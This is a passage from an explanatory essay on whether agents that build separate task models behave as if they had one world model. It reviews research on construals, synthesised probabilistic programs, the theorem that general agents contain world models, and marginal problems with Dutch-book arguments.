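For example, suppose each step through a maze subtracts 1 from the score, as does each obstacle included in the construal. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, so a plan that ignores it takes 20 steps and a plan that allows for it takes 12. Obstacle B is in a corner that no sensible route passes. The empty construal scores −20, A alone scores −12 − 1 = −13, B alone scores −21, and both together score −14. The best construal therefore includes only A.

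To find out whether people simplify in this way, the researchers had 161 participants navigate 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The 84 obstacles divided into high and low awareness largely as the formula predicted, with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention. People might simply remember obstacles near their path, so a second set of mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. Seventy-eight participants then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

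The researchers used two control groups to test whether seeing the maze or moving through it could explain the results. One group of 88 looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another of 80 followed a trail of markers along a path that an earlier participant had taken. The formula still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. In another version, obstacles were hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and the formula predicted which ones they uncovered and for how long. Ten alternative explanations, such as distance from the path and standard search algorithms, did not fully account for the formula's success either.

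These experiments are good evidence that people's attention follows the formula, at least in small mazes where every obstacle is visible. They do not show how anyone could use the formula to build a model. *U*(π<sub>c</sub>) depends on the real task, so computing it requires the full model that the construal is supposed to replace. The researchers' program tried every subset of obstacles, which takes 128 plans for seven obstacles and would take more than a billion for thirty. Ho and colleagues say they do not mean this search as a description of human thought, and they leave open how people find good construals.

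### Writing a new model for each question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, use a language model to do the finding. Their system starts from a short story, some observations and a list of questions. A typical story describes who beat whom in a canoe race and asks how strong each athlete is. The system then works in stages:

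1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code, with placeholders for quantities it has yet to define.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, along with a diagram of which quantities depend on which.
3. It turns this description into a *probabilistic program*, i.e. a program that generates possible versions of the story at random.
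4. An inference procedure runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and reads the answers off the rest.

In the earlier stages, the language model produces several candidates, scores them and passes the best to the next stage. The answers to all the questions come from the same runs, so they are consistent with a single joint distribution over the variables in the program.

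The researchers compared the system's answers with human judgements about tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people read brief descriptions and had to supply the connections themselves. In the third, 20 people invented extra facts that would change their predictions, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, and another 20 judged stories that included these facts. Participants answered eight related questions about each story, giving five answers per question to show how uncertain they were.

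In all three experiments, the system's answers were closer to people's than those of the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used alone, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The system's answers were generally about as close to people's as the answers of one half of the participants were to those of the other half. The advantage was greatest in the third experiment and small or absent in the biathlon. The language model alone tended to overreact to surprises, so one defeat could lead it to rate a runner with a good record as weak.

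The comparison measures how closely the answers match people's, which is only indirect evidence that they are right. It also involves a single language model, which is now rather old. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better when answering the questions directly and also to write better programs, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

The researchers claim coherence only within each program. In one program for tug-of-war, an athlete's effort does not depend on strength. In one for canoe racing, a strong athlete has a 5% chance of low effort and a weak one has an 80% chance. This difference may be reasonable for two sports with different athletes. But the system writes each program from scratch, and nothing would prevent it from making both assumptions about the same athletes in the same race.

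### The variable left out

Some programs also omitted the rule that a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds, even though the English description had just stated it. In the third experiment, many did not represent that a pulled shoulder weakens an athlete in later matches until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about time. The final stage accepts the first program that runs and produces answers, so the only safeguard against a missing variable is the language model's earlier evaluation of its own background description.

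The other methods can fail in the same way. A value-equivalent model may lack a variable that matters to a function outside the chosen set, and a list of affordances may lack a necessary action. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies construals to driving and gives the example of a driver who thinks only about the car in front, and so may pull out to overtake and hit a car in the passing lane. The probabilities and values inside such a model can be coherent, so no test of the model alone will reveal what is missing.

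Prediction errors can reveal a variable that the model omits, if the agent looks at more than their average. Suppose demand is high on 80% of days during a trade fair and on 20% of other days, and half of all days fall during a fair. A model that omits the fair and predicts high demand with probability 0.5 every day will be right on average. But if the fairs last for weeks, two successive days will both have high demand about 34% of the time, whereas the model implies 25% if it treats days as independent. Runs of similar errors suggest that the model omits something that changes slowly. Comparing the errors with other records, such as a calendar of local events, may then identify it.

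Some recent systems automate part of this process. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a language model write executable models of games with hidden information. It replays recorded play through each model, returns up to 20 mismatches to the language model and asks for a local repair, for at most three rounds. *RefineStat* (2025) applies statistical reliability checks to probabilistic programs and has a small language model rewrite the assumptions of those that fail. Both procedures can detect that a model is wrong more easily than they can find the cause. When a model lacks a variable, a list of mismatches will lead to the right repair only if that variable has left a trace in the records or the language model happens to guess it.

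Many prediction errors are also harmless. The firm's warehouse model could be wrong about the currency every day without causing a bad order. An agent should look for the omissions that matter for a task by comparing the rewards it expected from its plans with the rewards it received. But an error that is harmless in one task may cause harm in another, so an agent with several task models has some reason to record the harmless ones too.

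A model can be accurate until the agent acts on it. Suppose a firm's managers have used an express courier only when the roads were clear, on about half of all days, and 95% of the parcels arrived on time. A model that omits road conditions will predict 95%, matching the records. If the courier delivers only 55% on time on bad roads and the firm starts using it every day, the overall rate will fall to 75%. According to a commenter on the forum essay *On Goal-Models*, agents that choose actions by predicting what a successful agent would do have this weakness in general, and are easily misled if their training data leave out variables that influenced the original agent's choices.

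A missing action is even harder to notice, because an agent that chooses only listed actions never tries it. The small probability ε of choosing an unlisted action helps here too. It slows the search when the list is complete, but without it the agent could not learn from its own experience that an action is missing.

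## Whether competence across many tasks implies a world model

An agent that builds a separate model for each task may still behave as if it had a single model of everything. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent agents do not need such a model because the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can look at the world whenever it needs to know something, so it does not have to store a description. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) points out that such an agent could still have an *implicit* world model, meaning information about the world that an outsider could work out from the agent's behaviour.

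*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough goals must have an implicit world model, whatever its training and internal design. If the firm's agent from the earlier sections met the proof's conditions, its separate task models would together encode a global model.

### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with *transition probability* P, which stays the same over time and does not depend on earlier events. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates P̂ of all the transition probabilities, with a limit on their errors.

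A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal may require several simple goals in order, or allow alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs on a machine or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

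The agent's policy takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

If this holds for every goal of depth up to *n*, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, and each estimate satisfies

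|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and a depth of *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal (δ = 0) and at most 0.14 if its failure rate is δ = 0.5. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. At *n* = 201, the error for δ = 0.5 is at most 0.07.

The bound is less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01 and *n* = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02 even if δ = 0, so the agent's behaviour may not show whether the event is possible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons need to model only the more common transitions. An agent could therefore meet the conditions and still ignore a penalty as rare as the one that was likely to be absent from 100 delivery records.

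### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving a procedure that extracts the model. Suppose an order fills an empty warehouse with probability 0.9, and an outsider wants to find this number by questioning the agent. The outsider sets a goal with two alternatives:

- take action L now, then place ten orders with the warehouse empty, of which at most *k* succeed;
- take action R now, then place ten orders with the warehouse empty, of which more than *k* succeed.

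The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and it should choose the more probable one. It should take R if *k* is 8, because more than eight orders succeed with probability 0.74, and L if *k* is 9, because at most nine succeed with probability 0.65. The outsider raises *k* from 0 and notes where the agent switches from R to L. If an optimal agent switches at 9, the probability that an order succeeds must be between about 0.84 and 0.93. The outsider can repeat this for every transition, and needs only the agent's first action each time.

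In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) counts a goal with *N* trials as having depth 2*N* + 1. Each trial needs one simple goal for placing the order and another for its outcome, and the opening action adds one more. Depth 51 therefore allows 25 trials. The limit of 0.10 in the earlier example is also the standard deviation of the success rate in 25 trials with even odds. A higher failure rate makes the estimate less accurate because the agent may choose the wrong alternative when the two are almost equally likely.

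The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent does not have to be competent at every goal of depth *n*. But an agent that is excellent at ordering supplies may be very bad at these goals, because a firm would never ask for at most eight successes out of ten orders. Harwood and colleagues call the class of goals unnatural for similar reasons. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also suffice, and leave identifying them to future work.

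The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on records of random behaviour, made it more competent by lengthening the records, and repeated the training ten times with different records. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, however long the records were, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the goal depth the agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. The results are good evidence that the procedure can work even when an agent does not meet the worst-case condition, though only for a small artificial environment in which the agent could see everything.

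### What narrower agents reveal

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, even if it does not know how likely. If a courier is more reliable than the post, a firm should use the courier whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. The proof constructs an optimal myopic agent whose policy is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1, so its choices put no useful limit on the error in an estimate of that probability. A ranking of actions is therefore enough for a task model that serves only decisions of this kind.

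Many tasks last longer than one step but have a single purpose. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an optimal policy for one such task reveals about its environment. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state and maximises its total or average reward over time. An observer starts by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

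With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of the actions in an environment makes a different policy optimal, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰. This is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information, for any non-constant reward. That is very little information about an environment with 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

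By the same counting, optimal policies for ten different rewards can reveal at most 464 bits, or about a quarter of a bit per probability. An agent could therefore be perfect at ten tasks while its policies leave most of the environment undetermined. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs far more than ten goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) puts the number on the order of *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, where *n* is the depth of the goals. In this environment, a depth of 51 requires about 100,000 goals.

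### Weaker assumptions

Later papers relax the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes shows that a similar but looser bound holds for agents that sometimes do, but only if their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between L and R succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing. With 25 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the looser bound is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

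For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes finds that simpler goals, in which each alternative is an unbroken run of successes or failures, give a more accurate model. Suppose an optimal agent prefers trying for 21 successful orders in a row to trying for one failure, but prefers trying for one failure to trying for 22 successes in a row. The probability that an order succeeds must then be between about 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

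Nayebi requires only a low average failure rate over a set of either-or goals. Suppose the alternatives have chances of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that chooses the worse one a tenth of the time has a failure rate of 7.5% on this goal, so a low average limits how often it can choose wrongly. But if the chances are 0.55 and 0.45, an agent that always chooses the worse one has a failure rate of only 18%. A low average is therefore informative only if enough of the goals have a clearly better alternative.

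The assumption that the agent sees the whole state is harder to remove. Cifuentes's theorem still holds even if the agent sees only part of the state or none of it, provided the goals refer to the true states. An agent may then achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and notes that the theorem fails if the goals refer to observations. If all states look the same to an agent, it can achieve every possible goal about its observations without knowing anything about the transitions.

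In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of how the agent's observations change. They assume the environment restarts from time to time, so an outsider can recreate the same history and query the agent about it repeatedly. Restarts that only approximately recreate the agent's situation add a small, bounded error and greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

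Nayebi's approach to partial observation uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. If the agent can only bet for or against an event, its choice shows whether it treats the event as more likely than not. To find the probability, an outsider can let the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. So even short-sighted agents can reveal probabilities if their tasks include the right comparisons. The firm's agent reveals a probability whenever it names a fair price for a bet.

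*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* proves a version of the theorem for partial models, which cover only the actions that can achieve their intended effects. This version allows the agent to do badly on a small share of tasks. For example, if an agent matches the best policy on more than 99% of tasks of depth 50, the chance that an estimate is wrong by 0.17 or more is below 1 in 2,500. But the proof assumes that performance on each task is independent of performance on the others. This is doubtful for an agent with task models, because a variable missing from one model can make the agent fail at every goal that depends on that model.

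### An agent made of task models

The theorem applies to an agent with many models just as it does to an agent with one. A policy is any rule that turns goals and histories into actions, so a system that passes each goal to a different specialist counts as a single policy. In one of Cifuentes's illustrations, a policy consists of two separate rules, one for each goal. If a set of specialists were jointly competent at all the goals in the proof, an outsider could extract a global model from their choices, even if no specialist had one.

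But some of those goals cut across the specialists. A state in the theorem is a complete description of the environment, which for the firm means the fuel price, demand and the rival's price together. Each of the firm's task models covers only two of these. Imagine two worlds in which each variable is high in half of all weeks:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the variables are related | Independent | An odd number of them is high in 90% of weeks |
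| Any two given variables both high | 25% of weeks | 25% of weeks |
| All three high | 12.5% of weeks | 22.5% of weeks |

Every pair of variables has the same distribution in both worlds, so the firm's three task models, and every decision based on them, are the same in both. A goal of the kind in the proof would distinguish the two worlds. As *k* rises, an agent choosing between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" weeks out of 40 with all three variables high should switch from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at *k* = 5 in World 1 and at *k* = 9 in World 2. The firm's agent would have to switch at the same point in both worlds, so it would perform worse than the best policy in at least one.

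The theorem therefore implies that if such an agent is competent at goals that involve all the variables at once, its behaviour encodes how they vary together, however its designers have divided the work. Its behaviour doesn't have to encode anything beyond the separate models if it is competent only within separate blocks of tasks. The second case seems more likely for a firm, since people usually divide work into tasks so that nobody has to deal with everything at once.

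Nayebi describes a result about tasks that come in blocks as showing that competence selects for "informational modularity". The result limits how often the agent's memory can fail to distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets on the same test within a block. A single memory could meet this limit as well as separate ones, so the result does not show that the agent must have modules. The result also does not require the agent to know anything about how the blocks are related.

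The limit is also weak for rare tasks. Suppose the average failure rate is 1% and each relevant bet has a chance of at least 0.8 on one side. If a block makes up half of all tests, confusions of this kind can affect at most about 5% of the cases in that block. If the block makes up only 5% of tests, the limit rises to 53%. So an agent can have a good average record even if its model of a rare task is poor.

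An agent that encodes a global model may still be unable to use it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes what information the policy contains, but does not show that the agent plans with this information or knows that it has it. A switchboard with 100,000 competent specialists could not handle a new kind of goal unless someone first ran the extraction procedure and built an explicit model from the results. The theorem is therefore compatible with much of what Brooks claimed, including that agents can act intelligently without storing and consulting a description of the world.

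Savage's theorem derives probabilities from consistent preferences, and those probabilities may be badly wrong. The theorem by Richens and colleagues instead derives approximately correct probabilities from the agent's success in a real environment, without assuming that its preferences are consistent. They also describe a variant in which the agent only has to perform well by the standards of its own model. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Because this variant assumes that the agent has a single model, it cannot show that an agent with several must behave as if it had one.

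Accuracy limits incoherence. If the estimates an agent acts on in different contexts are all close to the truth, they must be close to one another, though not necessarily equal. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the bound at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.5 permits estimates of 0.37 and 0.63. If two sets of tasks led to these estimates and the agent also bet on them, an outsider could take 26 cents from it for each $1 bet. More competence would reduce the loss, but only perfect competence would guarantee no loss.

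Even a complete set of transition probabilities leaves some causal questions open. It gives the probability that demand and the rival's price will both be high next week, but not whether one influences the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing this. The agent would need to know it to keep performing well after someone altered the environment, and the theorem that Levine presents concerns that kind of competence.

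### Sequence models that learn separate rules

A neural network can predict sequences well without learning the general rule behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the positions of planets orbiting stars in simulations based on Newton's laws. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen.

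The researchers then trained the network a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's laws determine both the force and the orbit, so a network that had learned them should need few examples. But it predicted the force poorly. When the researchers fitted a formula to these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of narrow rules of thumb.

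In 2024, Vafa and other co-authors had studied the behaviour of sequence models on a single task. The newer paper introduces a test of how a model adapts to many tasks, which it calls an *inductive bias probe*. In the board game Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled games and see how it labels the others. They repeat this with many random labellings and measure two things:

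- how often the model gives the same label to two games that have reached the same board;
- how often it gives different labels to two games that have reached different boards.

A model that generalises from the state of the board should score well on both measures. A model that gave every game the same label would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

The networks generalised only weakly from the board in Othello, or from the underlying state in a set of lattice problems. Instead, they tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. A network needs to know only the legal moves to continue a game correctly, so the networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for their original task and lost others. A value-equivalent model drops variables for the same reason. The loss mattered in practice, because networks that did better on the probe also did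 better after further training on new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

These findings are consistent with the theorem. The orbit network chose no actions and had only one task, and it failed when given others. It shows that a network can be competent at a single task without learning the law behind its data, even when that law is simple and universal. Planets in the simulation did not affect one another, so simple geometric rules like Kepler's would have been enough to predict their positions.

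It is less certain that the networks had no information about the underlying state. Further training changes a network, and a small set of examples may not bring out something it has already learned. Other researchers look for such information directly by trying to predict the state from a network's internal activity. Nanda and co-authors did this for Othello in 2023, and their results depended on whether they labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Vafa and colleagues reply that a network's activity may contain several descriptions of the state, and that this method cannot show which one the network uses.

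Whether the network is coherent depends on how it behaves. If it had to price bets on the force acting on one planet, its prices could depend on which other solar systems were among its examples, even if those systems were irrelevant to the planet. An outsider could exploit the difference in prices, as with the firm's two estimates of demand.

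## Fitting probabilities from separate models together

Models that agree on every variable they share may still not fit together. The *marginal problem* is to decide whether given probability distributions over overlapping sets of variables fit together, meaning that some joint distribution has all of them as marginals.

Fritz and Chaves (2011), in *Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems*, illustrate this with three coins that can be flipped only two at a time. The first and second coins always land the same way up, and so do the second and third, but the first and third always land opposite ways up. Each coin is fair in both of its pairings, so the pairs agree about each coin on its own. But if the first coin matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third, so no joint distribution fits all three pairs. According to Svozil (2026), in *Quantum nonclassicality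 as a marginal problem*, George Boole studied this kind of problem in the nineteenth century, when he asked what conditions the frequencies of logically related events must obey.

### A sure loss from three coherent models

Suppose the fuel price, demand and the rival's price each go up or down next week with probability 1/2. Each of the firm's three models covers two of these variables and gives a probability of 0.9 that the two move in opposite directions. All three models then contain the same table of joint probabilities.

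| | Second variable up | Second variable down |
|---|---|---|
| First variable up | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| First variable down | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Each table is coherent, and the tables agree that every variable is equally likely to go up or down. But with only two directions, at least two of the three variables must move the same way. If fuel goes up and demand goes down, for example, the rival's price must move in the same direction as one of them. So either two or none of the three pairs move in opposite directions.

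An outsider can sell the firm a bet on each pair that pays $1 if the two variables move in opposite directions. The firm considers 90 cents a fair price for each bet, so it pays $2.70 for the three. It gets back $2 if two pairs move in opposite directions and nothing if all three variables move together, so it loses at least 70 cents. The loss is certain only if all three bets concern the same week.

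Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, use the extreme version of this example, in which every pair always moves in opposite directions. They also refer to the complete list of conditions for three two-valued variables, which contains 16 inequalities. Twelve only ensure that no table has a negative entry. The other four concern all three models at once, and one can write them in terms of the probabilities of opposite movement:

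- the three probabilities add up to at most 2;
- none of the three is greater than the sum of the other two (three inequalities).

The firm's probabilities add up to 2.7, which breaks the first condition, and the three coins break the second. If all the firm's models gave the same probability of opposite movement, they would fit together as long as that probability was no more than 2/3.

Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra, extends this to any number of models. As Svozil explains, whenever no joint distribution fits the given probabilities, they violate some linear inequality that every joint distribution satisfies. The coefficients of that inequality are the stakes for a Dutch book. Here they are all 1, so the outsider sells one bet on each pair.

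Svozil also reports that, as the physicists Garg and Mermin observed, one can always find numbers that add up to the right marginals if some of them may be negative. For the firm, any such solution assigns a total "probability" of −0.35 to the two cases in which all three variables move together. Since a probability can't be negative, no joint probability distribution fits the firm's prices.

Models that count how often things happened in the same complete set of weekly records can't conflict like this, because the records supply a joint distribution. The firm's tables could conflict if the models learned from different weeks, or if one of them took its numbers from a consultant. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) reviews *quantum contextuality*, in which some properties can't all be measured at once, and their statistics rule out fixed values that are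 the same in every combination of measurements. But a firm can record two prices and the level of demand in the same week, so it should treat a conflict as a sign that at least one model is wrong about that week.

### Joining two models

If the firm drops the hedging model, the conflict disappears. Let A be the fuel price, B demand and C the rival's price. The purchasing model supplies P(A, B) and the pricing model supplies P(B, C). One joint distribution that fits both is

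P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) P(B, C) / P(B).

*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) describes this formula as a way of drawing samples. One first draws a fuel price and a level of demand from the purchasing model, then draws a rival's price from the pricing model, using only cases with that level of demand. The probability that fuel goes up, demand goes down and the rival's price goes up is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.405. The eight possible cases have the following probabilities.

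| | Number of cases | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand moves against both prices | 2 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| Demand moves against only one price | 4 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| All three move together | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The fuel price and the rival's price move in opposite directions only in the middle row, so the probability that they do is 0.18. The two models are also compatible with any other probability from 0 to 0.2. Each model predicts that demand will move in the opposite direction to a price, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The two prices move in opposite directions when exactly one model is wrong. This happens 20% of the time if the models are never wrong in the same week, and never happens if they are always wrong in the same weeks. The hedging model's probability of 0.9 is 0.7 above the upper limit, and this gap equals the firm's guaranteed loss in dollars per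 set of $1 bets.

The figure of 0.18 assumes that once demand is known, the fuel price gives no further information about the rival's price. Neither model contains this assumption. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) notes that joint distributions built in this way satisfy extra independence conditions, which depend on how the given sets of variables overlap. Atserias and Kolaitis partly justify the formula, using an earlier proof by Malvestuto. Of all the joint distributions that fit two consistent models, the formula gives the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, so it adds as little information as possible. The result can still be wrong. If a general shock such as a strike tends to upset both patterns at once, the true probability will be below 0.18, and the firm will overpay for bets on that outcome even though no one can guarantee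 the firm a loss.

### Vorob'ev's theorem

Nikolai Vorob'ev found in 1962 that models that agree on their overlaps always have a joint distribution if and only if their sets of variables form an *acyclic* pattern. Barbosa (2014) emphasises in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* that this condition concerns only which variables the models share, so a designer can check it before estimating any probabilities.

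Atserias and Kolaitis describe a simple test for acyclicity, designed by Graham in 1979. Write down the set of variables in each model and repeat two steps for as long as either is possible:

1. If a variable appears in only one set, delete it.
2. If one set lies entirely inside another, delete the smaller set.

The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left at the end, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. With only the purchasing and pricing models, the fuel price appears in only one set, so step 1 deletes it. The purchasing set then contains only demand, which is also in the pricing set, so step 2 deletes the purchasing set. Step 1 then deletes the remaining variables. With all three models, every variable appears in two sets and no set lies inside another, so neither step applies and the pattern is cyclic.

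Pair models pass the test if they form a chain or if they all share one central variable and nothing else, no matter how many there are. They fail if three or more of them form a closed loop. Larger models can form a cyclic pattern that doesn't look like a loop. For example, four models that each cover a different three of the same four variables fail because every variable appears in three of the models.

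Adding a fourth model that covers all the firm's variables would make the pattern acyclic, since the other three sets of variables would lie inside the new one. The fourth model could not agree with all three tables at 0.9, so the conflict would remain, but the firm could detect it just by comparing each small model with the large one.

Acyclic patterns work because one can always add the models in an order where each new model's overlap with everything added so far lies inside a single earlier model. If the models agree on their overlaps, the new model agrees with the joint distribution built so far, and the division formula extends that distribution to the new variables. Xu and Cabello (2018), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility*, give a proof along these lines that adds one variable at a time. In a loop, the last model overlaps with two different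 earlier models. If the firm adds its hedging model last, that model shares the fuel price with one earlier model and the rival's price with the other, and those two models already restrict how the prices move together.

For pair models without loops, Jha and Nechita give the joint distribution as the product of all the pair tables, divided by each variable's own probability once for every model beyond the first that contains it. A chain of 29 pair models covers 30 two-valued variables and has 116 table entries. The full joint distribution has more than a billion entries, but the firm can compute any one of them with 28 multiplications and 28 divisions. Message-passing algorithms can use the same structure to answer broader questions.

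The other half of the theorem says that every cyclic pattern permits a conflict, which Atserias and Kolaitis show by constructing one. For a loop, each variable is either 0 or 1. Every model except the last requires its two variables to have an even sum, and the last requires an odd sum. Within each model, all the permitted combinations are equally likely, so each variable is 0 half the time in every model that includes it. Adding up all the sums counts every variable twice, so the total must be even, but the models together require an odd total. The coin example is the case with three variables.

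The same rule applies to databases. Suppose a firm keeps three tables. In the first, supplier X uses carrier 1 and supplier Y uses carrier 2. In the second, carrier 1 sails from the southern port and carrier 2 from the northern one. In the third, X ships from the northern port and Y from the southern one. Any two tables have the same entries in their shared column, but no single table of suppliers, carriers and ports could have produced all three. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work, proved in 1983 that agreement between every two tables guarantees a common source exactly when the pattern of columns is acyclic. Atserias and Kolaitis prove a theorem that includes both results. An agent that records only which combinations are possible, without probabilities, therefore also needs an acyclic pattern to have this guarantee.

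Models that overlap in a cycle can conflict, but they don't always. Jha and Nechita study how often randomly chosen pair tables fit together. Suppose every variable is equally likely to go up or down, and each pair has a randomly chosen probability, between 0 and 1, of moving in opposite directions. Three models in a cycle fit a joint distribution a third of the time, four fit two thirds of the time, and five fit 87% of the time. A real agent's models should fit together more often than random ones because they describe the same world, but Vorob'ev's theorem doesn't guarantee a fit when they form a cycle.

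### How far the models are from fitting

A firm can measure how serious a conflict is by its *exploitability*. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint mainly about language models, defines this as the greatest profit per unit staked that an outsider can guarantee by buying or selling bets at the agent's prices. The total staked is the sum of what the bets would pay if they all won. In the running example, the outsider stakes one unit by selling a third of a $1 bet on each pair, and the guaranteed profit is 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

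The exploitability also measures how far the agent's prices are from being coherent. It equals the smallest amount such that the prices can be made coherent without changing any one of them by more than that amount. Dragonevskiy credits this result to Schervish and co-authors (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015) and gives a short two-part proof.

If the prices can be made coherent by changing each by at most ε, no set of bets can guarantee a profit of more than ε per unit staked. At the coherent prices, no set of bets guarantees a profit, and going back to the original prices changes the profit on each unit staked by at most ε. The firm's three prices become coherent if each falls from 0.9 to 2/3, a change of about 0.233. The outsider's three bets already guarantee that much per unit staked, so no other strategy can guarantee more.

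The proof uses a game to show that the outsider can always reach this limit. The outsider chooses bets, and an opponent chooses the coherent beliefs used to value them. If the outsider moves first, they earn the greatest profit they can guarantee. If the opponent moves first, the outsider puts the whole stake on the claim whose price is furthest from the opponent's beliefs. The opponent therefore does best to choose the coherent beliefs nearest to the agent's prices, and the outsider earns the distance between the two. A minimax theorem shows that the order of moves doesn't change what the outsider earns in this kind of game, so the two amounts are equal.

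The definition can make a conflict look small. Suppose exactly one of 100 suppliers will be the cheapest next year, and for each supplier the firm pays 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if that supplier is the cheapest. The firm spends $10 and gets back $1, losing 90% of what it spends. But the stakes total $100, so the exploitability is only 0.09. In the three-model example, the exploitability is 0.233, even though the firm may lose as little as 26% of what it spends. How much money a firm could lose also depends on how many bets it is willing to accept.

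Repairing incoherent beliefs can help even if nobody offers a bet. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Predd and others to show that moving prices to the nearest coherent ones, this time measured by straight-line distance, reduces their total squared error in every possible case. For the firm, the nearest prices are again 2/3 for each pair. The total squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.67 if two pairs move in opposite directions, and from 2.43 to 1.33 if all three variables move together.

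The nearest repair is not always the best one. The firm could instead remove the sure loss by lowering only the hedging model's probability, from 0.9 to 0.2. If the two prices then move in the same direction and demand moves against both, the error is only 0.06. But if the hedging model was right that week and one of the others was wrong, the error rises to 1.46, which is worse than with no repair. To choose between these repairs, the firm needs evidence about which model is wrong, which exploitability does not provide.

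### The cost of checking

Checking whether the tables for three two-valued variables fit together is easy. The joint distribution has eight unknown probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to the entries in the tables. This is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly for its size. But Fritz and Chaves point out that *n* variables with *d* values each have *d*<sup>*n*</sup> unknowns, so an ordinary computer can handle a dozen variables, but the program soon becomes too large to write out as more are added.

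A cleverer method may avoid writing out all the unknowns, but probably not in every case. Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*, a result that Dragonevskiy credits to Georgakopoulos and co-authors (1988) and Pitowsky (1991). One can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

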